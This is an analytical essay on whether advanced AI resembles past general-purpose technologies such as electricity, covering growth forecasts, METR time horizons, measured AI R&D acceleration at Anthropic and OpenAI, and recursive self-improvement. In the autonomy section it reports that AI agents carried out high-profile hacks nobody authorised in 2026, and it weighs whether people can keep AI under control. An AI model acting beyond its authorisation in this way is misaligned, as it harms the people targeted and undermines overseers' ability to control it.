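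None of these scores measures impact, which forecasters can misjudge even when they predict capability well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who were roughly right about AI's test results in 2025 underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Hanson mentions a survey in which people expected it to take about twice as long for most workers to lose their jobs as for computers to become able to do almost everything. He considers these answers inconsistent, because employers would use computers if they were cheaper than workers. The answers could also reflect a reasonable belief that adoption takes time, and the history of automated shops and picture telephones gives that belief some support. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel about AI's overall impact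 on society by 2040, but nobody can score those answers yet.

### Why there is no false-alarm rate

This evidence is not enough to estimate even a rough range for the false-alarm rate. Suppose forecasters predicted a great impact for 100 technologies and were wrong about 75 of them. The false-alarm rate would be 7.5 per cent if 1,000 technologies in that period had no great impact, and 0.075 per cent if 100,000 had none. The studies count only the predictions, and the number of technologies depends on whether one counts whole families or single improvements.

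The share of predictions that failed ranges from about a quarter, for Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, to 97 per cent, for Luu's assessment of Kaku's predictions. Among predictions about markets and the use of technology, about two-thirds of those by the three science-fiction writers failed, as did more than three-quarters of the growth-market forecasts Schnaars reviewed. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a typical promising technology could apply the success rate to it directly, without knowing the false-alarm rate. But a growth market is a much smaller achievement than a transformed economy, so the success rate for predictions of transformation is probably lower than a quarter. If AI belongs with computers instead, the record of optimistic forecasts is much better, though most of those forecasts were about what computers would do and how many people would buy them.

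## Forecasts that treat AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology

Someone who compares advanced AI with steam, electricity and computers would expect it to change a great deal, but over several decades, because those technologies took that long. They would expect little change if they compared it with every past technology instead. The narrower comparison is biased because lists of general-purpose technologies leave out the candidates that never spread, so anyone who puts AI on such a list has already assumed that it will spread.

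The best-known argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, though the title has led many readers to think otherwise. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too. They deny that the transformation will be sudden or that people will lose control of AI.

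### Four stages from invention to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk with the same title as the essay, gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down:

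| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps people | Models can do things that they cannot do reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
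| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Of the four stages, invention matters least to their forecast. They accept that AI methods have improved quickly, but argue that even if methods improved infinitely fast, the effects would still have to wait for the other three stages.

AI products take time to develop partly because many skills are dangerous to practise. AlphaZero, a computer program, learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades because the cars had to practise on real roads. In offices, the obstacle is often unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to learn how each industry, or even each firm, does the work.

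Adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

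These stages also affect one another. Companies learn how to improve a product by watching people use it, so slow adoption delays improvements.

### The electrification of factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent for the last stage is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove shafts and belts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. They also had to give workers more freedom and to hire and train them differently. Learning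 how to make these changes took experiments in many industries.

This precedent combines two kinds of delay, because owners had to replace expensive buildings and machinery and also discover new ways to organise work. AI users face much less of the first delay, since most already own a computer, but they may face just as much of the second. The length of the delay also varies between general-purpose technologies. Steam took about twice as long as electricity to have its main effect on productivity.

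### Speed, control and later clarifications

Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to argue that people can keep AI under control. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of instructing AI systems and checking the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. Companies can audit AI systems, limit their access and fit automatic cut-offs. Some firms will neglect safety to get ahead, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once did, but regulators stopped this by making companies bear the cost of their carelessness.

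Past technologies seem to be weaker evidence about whether people can control AI than about how fast it will spread. The speed of spread depends largely on people and institutions, which are much the same whatever the technology is. But control depends on the machine itself, and earlier machines such as steamboats could not make their own plans. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that their economic and safety arguments overlap little and that a reader can accept one set without the other.

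In the same guide, they clarify that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and they think "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They were also puzzled by readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their forecast never assumed that AI would stop improving, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in it. This is consistent, but it means that test results, the most plentiful evidence about AI, can hardly support or weaken their view.

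In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. According to the statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides think AI will be at least as important as the internet and will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define this roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. However, they expect people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whereas the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

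Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have become more cautious about dismissing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

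### Turning the comparison into growth rates

Economists can forecast AI's effect on growth by assuming that it will match the effect of an earlier technology, as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did in 2024. They estimated that AI will add about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade if it matches the electricity boom of the 1920s, and about 0.8 if it matches the computing boom that began in the late 1990s. They also made a separate estimate based on the tasks that AI can perform. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises Aghion and Bunel's estimates as 0.5 to 1.3 points.

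The figure of 1.3 points is scaled from electricity's boom in the 1920s, which came about forty years after electricity first went on sale and only after factories had reorganised. Applying that figure to AI means assuming that AI is about to have a similar decade. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history to predict that AI's boom will take much longer to arrive. The history of electricity can't show whether AI today is more like electricity in the 1880s or in the 1920s, so a forecaster who relies on it has to decide that on other grounds.

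Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in 2024 without using any past technology. Like the growth accounting that Crafts applied to steam, his method multiplies the share of the economy affected by the average cost saving. He estimated that within ten years AI would take over or assist with tasks that make up about 4.6 per cent of the economy and cut their cost by about 15 per cent, which gives a gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year. This is an inside view of AI, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of what technologies usually do. It rests on what AI could do when Acemoglu wrote, and more capable systems could raise both the share of the economy affected and the cost saving.

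Estimates published in 2025 also varied widely. The OECD expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the most exposed countries. After ten years, output per worker would be 4 to 14 per cent higher than it would be without AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by only 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

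Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of American growth overall, and also for forecasts that assumed rapid progress, meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
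|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast barely differed from recent American growth, which had averaged about 2.4 per cent. Yet on average they gave a 61 per cent chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030. Their most common explanation for why such progress would add so little to growth was slow and uneven diffusion, and they cited electrification, cars and personal computers. Comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies therefore seems to have influenced their forecasts considerably.

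The economists also expected productivity, measured as output relative to all the labour and capital used, to grow by 1.2 per cent a year by 2030 and 1.5 per cent by 2050, up from about 1 per cent. Karger and colleagues describe this acceleration as roughly half the size of the one during the late-1990s computing boom by 2030, and about equal to it by 2050. That boom arguably added 0.65 percentage points to growth. Measured from the 2025 rate, the median forecasts are increases of 0.23 and 0.53 points, which are closer to a third and four-fifths of the boom's effect.

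The forecasts for rapid progress are more surprising, because the economists' 3.5 per cent is below the 4.1 per cent that America averaged from 1951 to 1973, although its population was growing faster then. The economists were much less certain about this scenario, and their pooled forecasts for the late 2040s gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 per cent. Some economic models allow for even faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite one by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year after AI can do nearly all work. The median economist's forecast makes sense if obstacles to adoption remain as strong as they were for computers, but it is harder to defend if AI can remove them.

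The final sample included only 69 economists, who were less experienced than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference. The survey is still good evidence about why forecasts differ. Disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

### Which technologies the experts compare AI with

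The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on the technological Richter scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9, and changes as great as the rise of humans are a 10, the top level. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the survey of April and May 2026, experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10, leaving 30 per cent for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

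The experts therefore divided their probability almost evenly between an impact like electricity's, a larger one and a smaller one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that when the panel first answered the question in 2025, it put the chance of an impact at least as large as electricity's at 63 per cent, and that figure is now 70 per cent. Average answers also rose modestly among people who responded both times, a comparison unaffected by changes in the panel. The experts' average went from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

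These answers are more consistent with the economists' growth forecasts than they first appear, because even at its peak steam added less than half a percentage point a year to British growth. But they are hard to reconcile with how long electricity took to have its impact. By 2040, fewer than twenty years will have passed since ChatGPT appeared, so experts who think AI will probably matter as much as electricity by then expect it to have that impact sooner than electricity did, unless they are counting effects that productivity figures miss.

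### Whether slow adoption means an ordinary effect

Mounk, interviewing Narayanan in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, objected that a change on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades. His objection is partly about the word "normal". The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the more substantial objection that Narayanan and Kapoor infer an ordinary outcome from a gradual start. Its author thinks that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. Electricity may show how long a general-purpose technology takes to reshape an economy without showing what the economy will look like afterwards.

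Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other work. They argue that even if AI one day does everything people do now, people will still have work, much of it specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. The essay's author doubts that there will always be more jobs to move to once AI can think and robots can do physical work. The author accepts that people might keep paying for some things because a human provides them, but has little confidence either way.

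Displaced workers have usually found other work in the long run, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they could do so because there were always tasks that machines could not do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. If it does, AI could do the new tasks too, including managing other AI. The joint statement nearly concedes this by accepting that strong AGI would be better than people at switching to new tasks. However, Karger and colleagues' survey suggests that theahura's summary is too simple, because economists disagreed widely even when they assumed that AI surpassed people at most tasks. People would still have some work in that scenario, and how much that work would slow everything else depends on the economy as well as on AI.

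### Whether AI is easier to adopt

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also disputes the speed. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis detector needs meetings, contracts and training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a question into a chatbot. The group expects AI companies to be among the most important early users, since they have few regulations to satisfy and already know how to use AI. It also questions the precedent of self-driving cars. Since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it suggests that the two decades spent developing these cars may reflect how inefficiently past AI learned from data, which could change.

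Other evidence suggests the delay might be shorter this time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that technologies have spread more quickly over time and that AI has spread faster than most. *AI is Not Normal Technology* proposes search engines, social media and smartphones as better comparisons than the personal computer, because they took off in years rather than decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but how many of them use it, for how long and for what matters more. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. The two sides also disagree about how widely doctors use chatbots. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical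 decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The questions were different and the samples probably were too, so both figures could be accurate.

"AI as Normal Technology" is less convincing when it discounts comparisons showing that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. It does so partly on the grounds that computers were expensive to buy. That would be a good reason if the comparisons were meant to show that people want AI more than they wanted computers. But if the question is how fast AI will spread, its low price is a reason to expect a shorter delay. The paper acknowledges that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. How much faster depends on whether buying equipment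 or reorganising work caused most of the delay in the past, and in factories the two happened together.

Early economic figures are unlikely to settle the dispute. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, America had average growth and less than 5 per cent unemployment, which seems to fit the view of AI as a normal technology. But in the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team also expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, though only barely. If both sides expect ordinary figures until then, they should change few minds. Similarly, no one could have judged electricity's eventual importance from American productivity in 1890, eight years after Edison's power station opened.

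## Whether AI shows the properties that would set it apart

Economic growth may look ordinary until about 2029 whether or not AI is an ordinary technology, so finding out sooner requires looking at AI itself. People usually give four reasons for setting it apart: it can do most cognitive work, it speeds up its own development, it acts without step-by-step direction, and it spreads unusually fast. Earlier technologies had milder versions of some of these properties. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and engineers have designed computers on other computers for decades. Merely having one of these properties is therefore weak evidence that AI is different, and it helps to write down what the "ordinary" and "different" views each predict before looking at the evidence.

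| Property | If AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | AI is far better at tasks that software can check than at tasks that need judgement | Skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement and to unfamiliar fields |
| Self-acceleration | AI helps researchers, but progress settles at a new pace or slows as discoveries get harder | Each advance speeds up the next, even without more staff or chips |
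| Autonomy | People set the goals, check the results and can stop the machine | AI completes long projects alone, sometimes in ways that nobody wanted |
| Spread and effect | Use grows quickly where it is easy, while profits and output follow years later | Output rises almost as fast as use, because AI also does the reorganising |

Rising test scores alone favour neither view, since both expect AI methods to keep improving.

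### Breadth and length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates their 50 per cent time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a system is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and finds that horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recently, they have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but considered its own test tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

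The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on a new set of tasks, most of the results fell within the original margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

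Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor also does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years may therefore reflect how little difficulty increased over that range. This cannot explain all of the growth, because horizons kept growing quickly after the best systems had passed 30 minutes.

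The more serious limit is that the tasks cover few types of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks involved software or research, although AI's abilities differ greatly between types of work. Developers can train AI on programming and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

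In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented the results. One task was to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. AI was also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and neither result surprised Kapoor.

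AI also does much worse in real research than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI on their own staff's work and found that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from test scores gave tasks 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

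The length of task that AI can handle, called its time horizon, depends heavily on the required success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own estimate that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. At the same company, the horizon is minutes if AI must be right four times out of five, and hours if half the time is enough. Both figures are useful, but a company can't hand over a job to a system that fails half the time unless somebody can easily spot the failures.

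Failure at the open-ended tasks is weak evidence for the ordinary view. If a sceptic had put the chance of failure in 2026 at 95 per cent, and someone who expects AI to match human judgement by 2030 had put it at 70 per cent, the failure would favour the sceptic's view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Success would have been much stronger evidence, favouring the other view by a ratio of 6, because the sceptic would have given it a 5 per cent chance and the other person 30 per cent.

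### Whether AI speeds up its own development

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 if the trend continued. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this as one of several methods that give similar dates.

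Yet in August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The two claims are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only about 35 per cent faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible.

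METR then examined the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. The table compares the resulting estimates.

| What the figure describes | Speed-up | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research, August 2026 | under 2 | Anthropic's public report |
| One leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's figures |
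| Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's analysis of Anthropic's index |
| The same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 | METR |
| Progress on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement |
| Individual productivity with the newest internal model | about 12 | informal polls of Anthropic's staff |

The index in the third row is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the data were analysed. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

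Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, since a company can spend more on things besides computing power for training, such as staff, experiments and the AI agents themselves.

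Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

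A twelvefold gain for individuals can also produce a much smaller gain for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the figure comes from Slack polls and interviews, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence. But even if the staff were right, Amdahl's law would limit the effect. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged,

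overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If 55 per cent of the work goes 12 times as fast, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Doing that 55 per cent instantly would make the job only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45 per cent would still take as long as before. Anthropic met this problem as Claude wrote more of its code and the time people needed to review the code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

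### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Almost any technology helps to improve itself to some degree, so a feedback loop in AI is very weak evidence that AI differs from past technologies (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for a stricter test by asking when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

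In their basic model, researchers and AI improve the efficiency of training methods, so that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. More efficient methods produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. The acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when methods become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. In the loop through AI, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by *c* per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by *b* per cent.

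Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If better AI raises *b* to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, which is why they have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily. Advanced AI would differ from them if the loop through AI brought the total to at least 1.

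Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in AI progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. These gains compound. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a year's progress would make research about 3.3 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, but 7.1 times at 15 per cent. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, although the gain per point has been increasing and could reach 15 per cent soon.

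A doubling of Anthropic's pace does not contradict this, because Anthropic's computing power and spending were also growing. Rapid progress by itself does not meet the test either. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match an old language model, GPT-2, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which is far faster than the steam engine improved, but such a rate would not be acceleration if it stayed constant.

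The loop could also weaken if AI cannot do some part of research, such as choosing good questions, or if there is too little computing power for experiments or too little good data. METR found no sign at Anthropic that such obstacles would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident because its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment.

The loop might instead become strong without having much effect outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving scores on tests of AI research, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could become very good at making training more efficient without becoming much better at running a hospital. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, so its finding is compatible with this outcome.

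Still, the measured doubling is the strongest evidence so far against the ordinary view. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a doubling on such measures had a 60 per cent chance if AI is different and a 20 per cent chance on the ordinary view, which allows for flawed measures and one-off gains, the likelihood ratio would be 3. The ratio for a further doubling from the new, higher pace would be much larger, since a one-off gain from better tools would not explain it.

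The companies' official warnings add less new evidence than they seem to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first of its released models to reach that level, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both judgements rest largely on the kinds of evidence already described, so counting them separately would count that evidence twice.

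### Acting without step-by-step direction

OpenAI's staff now delegate a lot of work to AI agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the company's figures, reports that the agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

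AI agents do some parts of AI development much better than others. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones. At Anthropic, too, METR was told that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

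This arrangement closely resembles the future Narayanan and Kapoor described, in which people instruct AI systems and check the results. Someone who expects full automation would also predict this arrangement for the years just before it. The amount of delegation therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it barely favors either view. Who supplies the main ideas could become more informative. If people still supply nearly all of them after several more years of better models, that will be hard to reconcile with rapid automation of research.

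AI agents also carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026 that nobody had authorised, and many outlets, including The Indian Express, discussed the risks these agents pose. A steam engine could not have done this, and a computer worm can spread without further instructions but cannot work out a new plan when it meets an obstacle. The likelihood ratio is well above 1 for the question of whether people can control AI as they controlled earlier machines. It is close to 1 for the question of how much AI will add to growth, because a system that exceeds its instructions may be no more productive and may be harder to sell.

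### Spread and effect

AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies, but like electricity and telephones, it has reached rich places first. In a 2025 report, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest, and Canada 2.9 times, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. A working-age person in Singapore accounted for about 23 times as much use as one in Nigeria. These figures cover only one company's product, but they suggest that a technology anyone with a phone can try may spread quickly and still be used more where incomes are higher.

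AI companies have adopted AI agents very quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62 per cent in a month. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. OpenAI does not pay those prices for its own models, so the figure measures use better than cost. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40 per cent of its people to keep the best coding agents for three months, but this was a stated preference that nobody had to act on.

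Both views can explain these figures, because both allow for fast adoption where adoption is easy. Heavy use by programmers in San Francisco is therefore only weak evidence for one over the other.

Activity figures are also a poor guide to economic effect. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounted for 2.6 million public code changes a week on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. This was 4.5 per cent of the total. Each change needs checking if the software matters. A change may fix a serious fault or add a feature that nobody uses, so the count could grow tenfold while the number of useful programs barely rose.

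More jobs may become suitable for AI as it grows more reliable. In a January 2026 study of Claude's use, Anthropic weighted the tasks in each occupation by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design, but it succeeded less often at longer tasks. Doing a large part of a job doesn't replace the worker, because somebody still has to do the rest and notice the mistakes.

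In the first few years, a gap between use and output is weak evidence for the ordinary view, because it is consistent with both views. The length of the gap matters more, as the slow electrification of factories suggests. If firms outside the AI industry turned heavy use into much higher output within two or three years, that would be hard to explain on the ordinary view. If the gap lasted another decade while AI became able to do most cognitive work reliably, people who expect AI to remove the obstacles to adoption by itself would have to explain why it had not.
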